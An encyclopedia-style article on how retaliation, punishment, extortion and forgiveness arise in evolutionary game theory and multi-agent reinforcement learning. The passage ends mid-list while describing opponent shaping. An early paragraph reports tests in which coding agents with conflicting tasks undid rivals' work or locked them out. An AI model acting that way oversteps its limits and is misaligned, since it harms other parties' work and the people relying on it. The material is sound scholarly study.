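# When learning agents in hostile populations come to retaliate or defend themselves

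## What retaliation and self-protection mean in games between learning agents

Retaliation and self-protection are responses to others who do harm, and they occur in people, animals and some computer programs that learn from experience. A learning agent changes how it acts in response to the results of its actions. Its co-players are the other agents whose actions affect its reward. A population is hostile to the agent when many co-players gain by harming, exploiting or obstructing it. The agent may then come to hit back, strike first, shut rivals out, give in or leave, although nobody programmed it to. Evolutionary game theory studies how such behaviour spreads through a population, and multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how it arises among programs that learn from reward in a shared environment.

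Wikipedia provides an early case of software agents undoing one another's work. Volunteers there run bots, programs that make routine edits, and some of these edits undo ("revert") those of other bots. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted these reverts in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. Over the decade, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 for human editors. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The raw count overstates the conflict, because bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. A replication, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), sorted the reverts by type. About 94% of those on English articles were routine upkeep of redirects and of links between language editions, and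 the replication identified 1.39% as fights.

Each of these bots followed a fixed rule about how a page should look and did not learn, so two bots with incompatible rules could keep undoing each other's edits indefinitely. An agent that adapts has more options when a rival keeps undoing its work. It can undo the rival's work in return, lock the rival out, give up, go elsewhere or ask a person to decide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents with conflicting tasks did most of these things.

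### Responses, triggers and costs

Retaliation means harming a co-player, or withdrawing cooperation from it, because of what it did before. Withdrawing help usually requires no immediate sacrifice and may even save effort, whereas a counter-attack uses time and resources and may provoke another attack.

Costly punishment means accepting a loss in order to impose one on another agent. Biologists often use a narrower definition, which Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, take from Clutton-Brock and Parker. In this definition, a victim accepts a temporary loss to reduce a cheat's payoff, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the victim, who ends up better off. This excludes punishment that fails, which makes the definition awkward for studying whether punishment works. The broader definition applies whether or not the punishment succeeds.

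Pre-emption means attacking or disabling another agent before it has done harm. The agent acts on a prediction, so it risks attacking a co-player that would have been harmless and losing any cooperation the two might have had. Locking a rival out can be retaliation or pre-emption, depending on whether the rival has already done harm. An agent that yields loses the thing in dispute, and one that calls for help loses time and gives up some control over the result.

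Exit means refusing or ending an interaction instead of fighting or yielding. The agent gives up what the relationship would still have produced and may have to look for another partner. In people, leaving and punishing respond to different information. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) had one player divide $4 by rolling either a die that usually gave the roller everything or one that usually split the money evenly. The choice of die showed the roller's intention, but luck could produce the opposite result. Of the 31 partners who could fine or reward the roller, 14 took account of the intention and 14 of the result. Of the 31 who could only stay or switch to a new roller, 24 took account of the intention and 8 of the result. Martin and Cushman reasoned that intentions matter to someone deciding whether to stay because they predict a person's future behaviour better than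 accidents do.

An experiment's results also depend on the actions it allows. Raihani and Bshary point out that outside the laboratory people often withhold help, expel an offender or walk away. They suspect that laboratory games show so much punishment partly because players can do little else. Simulations in which agents can only attack or endure attacks may show more retaliation for the same reason.

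Deterrence is an effect rather than an act. An agent deters others when it changes their behaviour by making itself unprofitable to harm. A counter-attack may do this, but so may a lock that makes theft too slow to be worthwhile. A counter-attack does not count as deterrence if the attacker's behaviour stays the same.

These definitions describe an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and make no reference to anger, fear or intent. A policy is retaliatory if an agent following it treats a co-player worse after harm than it would have done without the harm. Even in people, the motive for punishment can differ from its function. Martin and Cushman note that the urge to punish is largely retributive, and argue that evolution favoured it because it teaches others to behave better. An observer who sees only moves cannot tell a furious person from a short computer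 program that follows the same policy.

### The donation game

Much of the theory rests on one small game, which *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. In the donation game two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent receives:

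| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 0 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Retaliation is possible only if the players meet again. After each round of the repeated game, the same two players meet again with probability w, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). If the co-player plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. With w = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and an agent that always cooperates can expect 2 points a round, or 20 in total, while one that always defects gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. With w = 0.2, the average game lasts only 1.25 rounds,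 so always cooperating earns an expected 2.5 points and always defecting still earns 3. Tit-for-tat responds to defection the same way in both games, but the short game usually ends before it can retaliate.

The repeated game also allows a numerical measure of retaliation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe a policy by p, the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after it defected. The difference, r = p − q, is the degree of reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has r = 1. Always cooperating and always defecting both have r = 0, because neither depends on what the co-player did. By this measure, an agent that always defects is not retaliating, even though it harms everyone it meets.

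### How a policy changes

Retaliation can become common in a population without any individual learning it. Agents with higher payoffs may leave more copies of themselves (selection), or other agents may copy their policies (imitation). Suppose that half of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the other half always defects, and w = 0.9. A tit-for-tat player earns 20 against another tit-for-tat player and −1 against a defector, an average of 9.5. A defector earns 3 against a tit-for-tat player and 0 against another defector, an average of 1.5. Tit-for-tat spreads from this start by selection, even though every agent keeps its policy for life.

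In reinforcement learning, an individual agent observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Each step of delay usually multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count for less. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that 1 − γ can also represent the chance that the process ends after each step. γ is then the chance that the process continues, like w in the repeated game.

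Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step the agent moves the entry for the action it has just taken a little way towards a new estimate:

new estimate = reward received + γ × (highest entry for the situation the agent is now in)

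The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another in case the estimates are wrong. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) applies such tables to the repeated donation game, with agents that remember only the last round. There are four possible last rounds and two actions, so each table has eight entries. An agent can play tit-for-tat without representing a grudge, because it only needs defecting to have the higher entry after the co-player defects, and cooperating to have the higher entry after the co-player cooperates.

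Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the numbers that define a policy, which may be just p and q or the millions of weights in a neural network. They shift these numbers in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. A program normally estimates that direction from experience, by making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Wolfe and Plotkin study an idealised version in which each agent calculates the direction exactly, against everyone else in the population, and then takes a step whose size depends on its learning rate. Such learners are short-sighted because they don't consider how the others will react to the change.

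### When the co-player learns too

Reinforcement learning for a single agent assumes that the probabilities of an action's results in a given situation do not change over time. This assumption fails when a co-player is also learning. Suppose an agent learns over thousands of rounds that its co-player forgives every defection, so it defects more. The co-player then learns that forgiving lowers its reward, and stops. The agent's estimates are now out of date, and when the agent corrects them, it changes the problem that the co-player has to solve. Albrecht and colleagues call this the moving target problem and warn that it can cause the agents' learning to cycle.

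Agents can also become defensive when nobody is hostile. Albrecht and colleagues use the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, while hunting hare brings 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Early in training the agents act more or less at random. Against a partner who picks each option half the time, hunting stag brings 2 on average and hunting hare 2.5, so both agents learn to hunt hare. Once both do, hare is the better choice for each of them, and they get 2 each instead of 4.

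Other agents can also steer a co-player that learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work out, within a single game, what kind of opponent it faced and to adopt the best reply. They then froze that agent's parameters, so that it still adapted within each game but no longer changed between games, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion. It exploited the first agent's readiness to adapt, getting it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the reward for itself. Deterrence also depends on a co-player's readiness to adapt, because no response can deter one that defects whatever happens.

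What an agent learns therefore depends heavily on its training partners. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Mixed-play involves agents that use different learning methods, as in a market where rival firms run their own trading programs. A hostile population is more likely to resemble mixed-play. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison of several learning algorithms under mixed-play, in which no method was the clear winner.

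### Changing the co-player or limiting the damage

In the repeated donation game, as Wolfe and Plotkin write it, an agent's average payoff per round is b times the co-player's rate of cooperation, minus c times its own. An agent can therefore gain by getting the co-player to cooperate more, or by cooperating less with a co-player that gives nothing back. Tit-for-tat does the latter against an opponent that always defects. With w = 0.9, an agent that keeps cooperating with such an opponent expects to lose 10 points. Tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and then defects, which saves 9 points without changing the opponent's behavior.

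Costly punishment offers no such saving. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection and the agent loses 1 point by punishing. If the punishment leads to lasting cooperation, the agent gains 2 points in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, or 18 in all, so a 6% chance of success is enough to justify punishing. If the co-player never changes, the agent loses the point and gains nothing.

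Raihani and Bshary think researchers have neglected one exception. Where success depends on doing better than others, punishment that reduces the target's payoff more than the punisher's improves the punisher's relative position "independently of any change in the target's behaviour". They doubt that punishment usually reforms anyone. In several two-player experiments, defectors returned to cooperation because their partner had cooperated, and being fined had no additional effect. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* describes a trust game in which 44% of participants paid to punish a partner who had defected. The punished partners then returned less and were more likely to punish back. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* summarises a related dispute among researchers who study animal behaviour, some of whom prefer the word "harassment" for aggression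 that stops an unwelcome act at once but has no clear effect on the target's later behaviour.

Evidence about learning agents has to show whether a response benefits the agent by changing what the co-player does, or only by limiting the damage. A simulation allows a fairly direct test. The experimenter records the co-player's moves in a game where the agent does not respond, then replays them unchanged against an agent that does. Any improvement against the recording comes from limiting the damage, because the recorded moves are fixed. If the agent does better still against the live co-player, the additional gain comes from changing what the co-player does.

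## Which populations favour retaliators under natural selection

Natural selection favours retaliation when retaliators leave more offspring than the animals around them, which depends on how those animals behave. Biologists first studied the question in fights between members of one species. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not strike an opponent that exposes its unprotected side. Biologists usually explained this restraint as protecting the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of animal conflict*, looked instead for a benefit to the individual, and proposed that attacking is unprofitable when opponents hit back. According to Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, the idea seems to have come from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

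Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests in which two animals took turns to make a harmless move, make a dangerous move or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning brought 60 points, a serious injury cost 100 and a scratch cost 2, and uninjured contestants received up to 20 points for a short contest. The simulation had five strategies:

- A mouse never makes a dangerous move and flees from one.
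- A hawk always makes dangerous moves until it wins or is badly hurt.
- A bully attacks harmless opponents but backs down if they keep fighting.
- A retaliator makes harmless moves until the opponent attacks, then attacks in return.
- A prober-retaliator does the same, but occasionally attacks to see whether the opponent will resist.

Each pairing met 2,000 times. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

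| | vs retaliator | vs hawk | vs mouse | vs bully | vs prober-retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Bully | 11.9 | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| Prober-retaliator | 26.9 | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

In a population made up almost entirely of retaliators, a hawk's average payoff is −18.1 and a retaliator's is 29.0, so hawks cannot spread. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare mutant can invade once almost everyone follows it.

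But a mouse among retaliators also earns 29.0. When there is such a tie, the formal definition later in the same paper requires that retaliators do better against mice than mice do against each other. Both earn 29.0 there too, so the retaliator doesn't meet the definition. Leimar and McNamara add that in 1975 Gale and Eaves disputed the numerical correctness of the result.

Even if the numbers are right, a second outcome is possible. In a population of about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, both strategies average 20.4. A rare retaliator would average 11.4 and a rare mouse 19.5, so neither could spread, although the mouse falls only slightly short. *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (Zeeman, 1980) reports a similar result for a version with four strategies, in which retaliators were only weakly stable. When Zeeman adjusted the game so that small changes in the payoffs no longer mattered, both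 retaliators and a mixture of hawks and bullies became properly stable.

### How doves weaken a population of retaliators

The simulation later gave rise to a simpler game with a single move, as Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, recount. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2, and an injury costs 4. Two doves share the prize, and a dove that meets a hawk leaves with nothing. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A retaliator behaves like a dove towards doves and other retaliators, and like a hawk towards hawks. Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, give these payoffs:

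| | vs hawk | vs dove | vs retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A hawk among retaliators earns −1, while the retaliators earn 1. Doves also earn 1 there, so selection does not remove them, and their share of the population, d, can rise by chance. A rare hawk then earns 2d − (1 − d), or 3d − 1. Hawks can invade once d is above two thirds, because a rare hawk then earns more than 1.

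Hawks that fail to establish themselves still lower the ratio of retaliators to doves. A dove runs from a hawk and gets 0, while a retaliator fights and gets −1. Doves and retaliators get the same payoffs against everyone else, so in any mixed population a dove's average payoff exceeds a retaliator's by exactly the share of hawks. Each failed invasion therefore brings the population closer to the two-thirds limit. Doves benefit when retaliators drive hawks off but share none of the losses from fighting, a problem that also arises in groups where only some members punish.

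Retaliators also have trouble returning after hawks have taken over. In a population of hawks alone, a retaliator earns −1, the same as a hawk, and a dove earns 0, so doves spread first. Selection then leads to a stable mixture of half hawks and half doves, in which both earn 0.5 and a rare retaliator earns 0. Everyone would earn 1 in a population of doves and retaliators, but selection cannot produce that population from a few retaliators, because retaliators earn more than hawks only when there are more than half as many retaliators as doves.

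Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, found that the decline can repeat. In their version of the five-strategy game, mice accumulate by chance among retaliators until attackers can invade. If winning the prize helps an animal more than an injury harms it, the population then returns to retaliators, and mice can start to accumulate again.

Mistakes further disadvantage retaliators. In an example by Kleshnina and colleagues, players sometimes carry out a different strategy from the one they chose. Hawks take over when mistakes are frequent. When mistakes are rarer, doves displace retaliators, and a mixture of hawks and doves is evolutionarily stable. Retaliators probably do worse because accidental attacks draw them into fights that doves avoid.

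Retaliation cannot protect an animal that the first blow disables. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first would be advantageous and hawks would be stable. Selection would also favour hawks if retreating were as harmful as being injured, as it might be for an animal with only one chance to breed.

Leimar and McNamara think this last condition explains more about real animals than retaliation does. An animal with little to gain from surviving a defeat has little reason to fear retaliation. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously over mates, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge in a fig.

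### How many tit-for-tat players it takes to beat defectors

*Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* likens the retaliator to tit-for-tat. Both respond to harm in kind, but a retaliator does so by starting a damaging fight, whereas tit-for-tat in the donation game only stops giving up payoff to benefit the other player.

Suppose that a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects. Two tit-for-tat players then earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A defector takes b from a tit-for-tat player, which loses c, and two defectors earn nothing. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average when

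x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c > xb

which simplifies to

x > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours tit-for-tat only if it makes up more than about 5.6% of the population when w = 0.9, or more than 50% when w = 0.5. When w is one third or less, the game is too short for selection to favour tit-for-tat at any share.

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors always loses, even if the game is long, because it has nobody to cooperate with and gives away c every time it meets someone new. In the formula, x is really the chance that a tit-for-tat player meets another one. Tit-for-tat players who live close together or choose their partners can therefore succeed while they are still rare in the whole population. At w = 0.9, they need only one in 17 of their encounters to be with another tit-for-tat player.

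### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat has a serious weakness when players make mistakes. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident in round 2 (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who slips | C | D | C | D | C |
| Other player | C | C | D | C | D |

The players now take turns retaliating for each other's last defection until the game ends or one of them makes another mistake. During this time, each earns 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 1 instead of 2. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both players defecting every round. In a very long game they cooperate only half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

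Generous tit-for-tat ends a run of retaliation by cooperating after a defection with probability q. Each round of retaliation therefore has a chance q of being the last, and cooperation returns after 1/q rounds on average, or three rounds when q = 1/3.

Too much forgiveness makes defection the better strategy. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c now and raises a reactive co-player's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, the degree of reciprocity. If the co-player's cooperation is worth b and another round follows with probability w, the expected gain is wbr, so cooperating is better than defecting when wbr > c. With w = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, r must be above 0.37. A player that always answers cooperation with cooperation can therefore forgive up to 63% of defections before its partner would do better by always defecting.

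*Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1992) showed how selection could lead to generous tit-for-tat, which retaliates against most defections but forgives some. The paper simulated a large set of random strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. Strategies close to always defecting spread first, by exploiting the more cooperative ones. Removing them required a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the initial set. This strategy eventually overtook the defectors and was then replaced by generous tit-for-tat, which forgave about a third of defections under the payoffs used. Agents that learn by following reward gradients can also arrive at generous tit-for-tat.

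Leimar and McNamara mention two other strategies that can end a feud and can be evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat does not hit back when another player retaliates for its accidental defection. Win–stay, lose–shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get a bad result and return to cooperation. But against a player that always defects, win–stay, lose–shift cooperates every other round and loses 1 point each time.

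Tit-for-tat, like the retaliator, is vulnerable to the spread of harmless players. Leimar and McNamara note that if nobody makes mistakes, a player that always cooperates does just as well among tit-for-tat players as they do, so tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable. Unconditional cooperators can then multiply by chance. In the example with w = 0.9, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population. Defectors can also invade if tit-for-tat players forgive more than 63% of defections, because a defector gains as much from a population that forgives 63% of defections as from one in which 63% of the players always cooperate.

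Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied finite populations that cycled from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperating and back to always defecting, in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*. Under some conditions, the population spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat, even though always defecting was the only strategy that scored strictly better against itself than any other strategy scored against it.

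The evidence that animals follow such strategies is weak. Leimar and McNamara report that rats in prisoner's dilemma experiments commonly ended up not cooperating much of the time. In one experiment they cooperated more, but their choices did not match tit-for-tat or win–stay, lose–shift. Blue jays learned to cooperate only when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the partner did. The theory describes what selection would do if animals played these games, but it is uncertain how often they do.

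### Extortion

A player can also use a retaliatory policy to take an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Their general proof uses determinants, but the result is easier to see in the donation game.

Suppose an extortioner always defects after its co-player defects, and cooperates with probability 0.6 after its co-player cooperates. If the co-player cooperates in a share y of a very long series of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y. With b = 3 and c = 1, the extortioner earns 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y a round and the co-player earns 1.8y − y = 0.8y. The extortioner gets three times as much, whatever y is. If the co-player never cooperates, both get nothing, so a co-player that cares only about its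 own payoff does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.8 a round. Tit-for-tat is the same rule with a probability of 1 instead of 0.6, and it gives both players equal payoffs.

Extortion works less well when extortioners become common, because two extortioners who meet soon stop cooperating and earn 0. A player that always cooperates earns 0.8 among extortioners and can therefore invade. If only these two strategies are present, they settle at one third extortioners and two thirds cooperators, much as hawks and doves coexist. Everyone then earns 1.6, less than the 2 that cooperators would earn among themselves. A player that always defects would earn 2 in this mixture, so it could invade.

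Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* that extortioners do not last in reasonably large populations but can help cooperation to begin. In the example, an extortioner among defectors earns 0 a round in a long game, as the defectors do, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once extortioners make up more than 56% of the population, an unconditional cooperator gains more from them than it loses to the remaining defectors.

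*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Stewart and Plotkin (2013), examined generous strategies that impose a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs. When cooperation breaks down, a generous player loses more than its co-player. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies could replace uncooperative ones and resist being replaced.

Extortioners survive in very small populations, where beating the others matters more than earning a high payoff. One cooperator among two extortioners earns 0.8, while each extortioner earns 2.4 from the cooperator and 0 from the other extortioner, an average of 1.2. With four extortioners, their average falls to 0.6, below the cooperator's 0.8.

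Extortion can also persist between two populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then meet only members of the other population and not each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that the population that evolved more slowly benefited, because the faster one adapts to its partners as they are, and the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. The extorting agent that Weis and colleagues trained had a similar advantage, because its partner adapted quickly within each game.

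### When hostility favours retaliators

Hostility favours retaliation in some of these populations but not in others. In the donation game with c = 1 and w = 0.9, tit-for-tat loses 9 points fewer to each constant defector than unconditional cooperation does, so it gains an advantage of 0.9 points a game when 10% of the population are defectors. In the hawk–dove–retaliator game, retaliators score 0.1 points less than doves when 10% of the population are hawks. Neither the defectors nor the hawks change their behaviour in response. Tit-for-tat does better because it loses fewer points by refusing to cooperate, whereas retaliators do worse because they lose more points by fighting back than they would by running away. Even tit-for-tat cannot spread if there are too many defectors, because it then meets too few cooperative partners.

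Retaliation does better when the aggressors back down. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, a retaliator earned 37.6 points more than a mouse against a bully and 41.8 points less against a hawk. If hawks and bullies are the only aggressors, retaliators therefore outscore mice only where bullies outnumber hawks by at least 11%. But hawks do even better against bullies, averaging 74.6 points to a retaliator's 57.1, so a population full of bullies may favour hawks over retaliators.

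Schuster and colleagues identified one case in which bullies keep retaliators in the population. It arises when the prize is worth less than the time that two peaceful contestants waste competing for it. With a prize of 4, a combined loss of 6 from wasted time and a loss of 10 from injury, the population settles at one third bullies and two thirds retaliators. Bullies survive because they leave early and waste no time on retaliators. Mice cannot become more common by chance, as they do when the rest of the population is all retaliators, because they surrender every prize to the bullies.

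Since retreat is the best reply to a hawk, an aggressor can gain by appearing impossible to deter. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that this may explain why some threat displays look like uncontrollable rage. If many animals fake the display, selection favours opponents who call their bluff, so it works best when it is hard to fake. They gave the example of musth, a periodic state in adult male elephants. Glands on the male's head release a dark fluid, and other elephants that see or smell it keep out of his way.

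## How reward-driven learners come to retaliate in repeated games

Agents that learn from reward often end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although they would all earn more by cooperating. Some learn to retaliate instead, which makes cooperation worthwhile for their co-players. The outcome depends largely on how strongly the co-players respond to an agent's moves while it is learning.

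### When cooperating more pays

Suppose an agent cooperates in a share x of the rounds of a very long donation game. Its co-player cooperates with probability q after a defection and q + r after a cooperation, where r is the co-player's degree of reciprocity. The co-player therefore cooperates in a share q + rx of the rounds. The agent gains b in each of those rounds and loses c in each round in which it cooperates itself, so its average payoff per round is

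b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Cooperating more raises this payoff only if r is greater than c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin base their analysis of learning on this threshold, which is the earlier condition wbr > c applied to a game that practically never ends.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. A co-player that returns cooperation 90% of the time and forgives 40% of defections has r = 0.5. Against it, an agent earns 1.7 a round by always cooperating and 1.2 by always defecting. If the co-player forgives 70% of defections, r falls to 0.2. Always cooperating still earns 1.7, but always defecting now earns 2.1, so an agent that follows its own reward learns to exploit the more forgiving co-player.

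Wolfe and Plotkin's learners adjust p, their probability of returning cooperation, and q, their probability of forgiving a defection. Against any single co-player, both rise if that co-player's r exceeds c/b and fall if it is lower. Retaliation can still develop because p and q change at different speeds. An agent uses p only after its co-player has cooperated, and q only after its co-player has defected. Among constant defectors, an agent therefore soon stops forgiving, but its p hardly changes, so it would still return cooperation if anyone offered it.

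### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.5, so agents gained from cooperating more only against co-players with r above 0.5. Every agent started with a random p and q, which a small error rate kept between 0.001 and 0.999. All agents in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other ranged from 0.01 to 0.39.

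At the start, only about one agent in eight had r above 0.5, so every agent gained by cooperating less. Fast learners soon lost both their forgiveness (q) and their readiness to return cooperation (p). Slow learners changed little until most of the population was already defecting, and then they stopped forgiving but kept a high p. In a population consisting only of constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p.

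When all agents learned at the same rate, none lagged behind in this way. Once they had all stopped forgiving, the average p was higher than in the population with varied rates, but the highest values were lower.

Both populations then went through a long period in which nobody forgave and p changed very slowly. Agents with a high p had the most to gain from cooperating, because they could sustain long runs of cooperation with one another. The population with varied rates had enough of these agents for p to rise, and each rise made cooperation more rewarding for the rest. Soon after step 4,500, agents in this population began to forgive again. By step 5,800, all of them returned cooperation almost every time and forgave 41% of defections on average. In the population with equal rates, p sank until everyone defected constantly.

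The cooperative population moved slowly towards generous tit-for-tat, in which agents forgave about half of all defections. At that level r is 0.5, so a co-player earns the same whatever it does, and no agent has a reason to change. As average forgiveness approached this level, several of the most forgiving agents began to exploit others by returning less cooperation, and most of the population responded by forgiving less. All but one of these exploiters then went back to returning cooperation.

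To check what had decided the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once all the agents had stopped forgiving. Agents that had learned at varied rates until then still arrived at generous tit-for-tat after switching to a single low rate, while those that had learned at equal rates still ended up defecting after switching to varied ones. Slow learners therefore matter early on, when they are still ready to reciprocate and the others no longer are. Selection in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation similarly needed a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the initial set.

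Wolfe and Plotkin proved that an unforgiving population will reach constant defection if its p values are low enough, and the population with equal rates met this condition by step 1,900. They also proved a condition for reaching tit-for-tat, but it applies only to agents that cannot become forgiving again, and the population with varied rates began to forgive before meeting it. Finally, they proved that generous tit-for-tat is the only resting point among agents that practically always return cooperation. The evidence that slow learners rescue cooperation, and that the population then approaches generous tit-for-tat, comes from simulation.

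Whether learning rates are equal or varied also affects how a population recovers from a disturbance. If all agents are playing generous tit-for-tat and become slightly more forgiving, a population with equal and sufficiently low learning rates provably never returns to that strategy. Populations with varied rates went back to reciprocating cooperation after all 500 simulated disturbances.

Small random errors in the updates also helped a population with equal learning rates move away from defection, much as varied learning rates did. But two error-prone learners on their own still ended up defecting.

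### Why simple learners defect, and what they can observe

Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Wolfe and Plotkin list that study among several in which learners often failed to cooperate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same with pairs of gradient learners. In their game, each player got −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The learners averaged −1.98 over 50 runs.

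This happens because a randomly chosen policy has an r of zero on average, which is below the threshold, so both agents usually begin by learning to defect. Once both defect whatever the other does, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

An agent that cannot observe its co-players cannot retaliate against particular acts. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) studied Q-learners on a grid, where each played its nearest neighbours. Each agent's table recorded only its own last move, so the agent could not respond to its neighbours' moves. On a full grid, most agents defected. Some cooperation survived, perhaps because in this version of the game an agent facing a defector scored no worse by cooperating than by defecting.

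In another experiment, where agents could only copy their most successful neighbour or move away, cooperation disappeared at almost all population densities. It survived when agents could also stay put and keep their current strategy. Agents that did so may have helped in the same way as Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners, by continuing to cooperate while others stopped.

Observing more does not always help. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that used neural networks to estimate the value of each action. Every agent saw its opponent's last move, which the opponent might have made against a different agent. They define a retaliator as an agent that copies that move, whether it was cooperation or defection.

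When agents met random neighbours in a network, those with many neighbours tended to defect. In one type of network, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked. Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, which has much the same effect as shortening the game.

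In a second experiment, agents could choose their partners, and cooperation became common when they saw only an opponent's last move. Defectors could not tell retaliators from unconditional cooperators, since both had usually just cooperated, so they often chose partners that retaliated. With a record of the last 5 or 10 moves, defectors could pick out the unconditional cooperators. Mutual cooperation still became common, but it peaked only after about 100,000 rounds, compared with 50,000 when agents saw only one move.

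Cooperation suffered most when agents knew who their opponent was but saw only its last move. Mutual cooperation then made up less than 30% of interactions. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. A defector only needs to learn how to treat the one victim it selects, while a cooperator attracts many partners and must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. The effect largely disappeared when agents saw a longer record of past moves, probably because they could then respond to how an opponent behaved instead of learning a separate response to each individual.

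### Learning to steer a co-player's learning

The simple learners described so far treat a co-player's policy as fixed when they update their own. In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses its policy partly to influence what the co-player learns next. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let θ₁ be the numbers that define the agent's policy and θ₂ those that define the co-player's. V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards. A simple learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest. A LOLA agent makes its update in three steps:

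1. It predicts the co-player's next update, Δθ₂, by assuming that the co-player will move θ₂ in the direction that raises V₂ fastest.
2. It estimates its own reward after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
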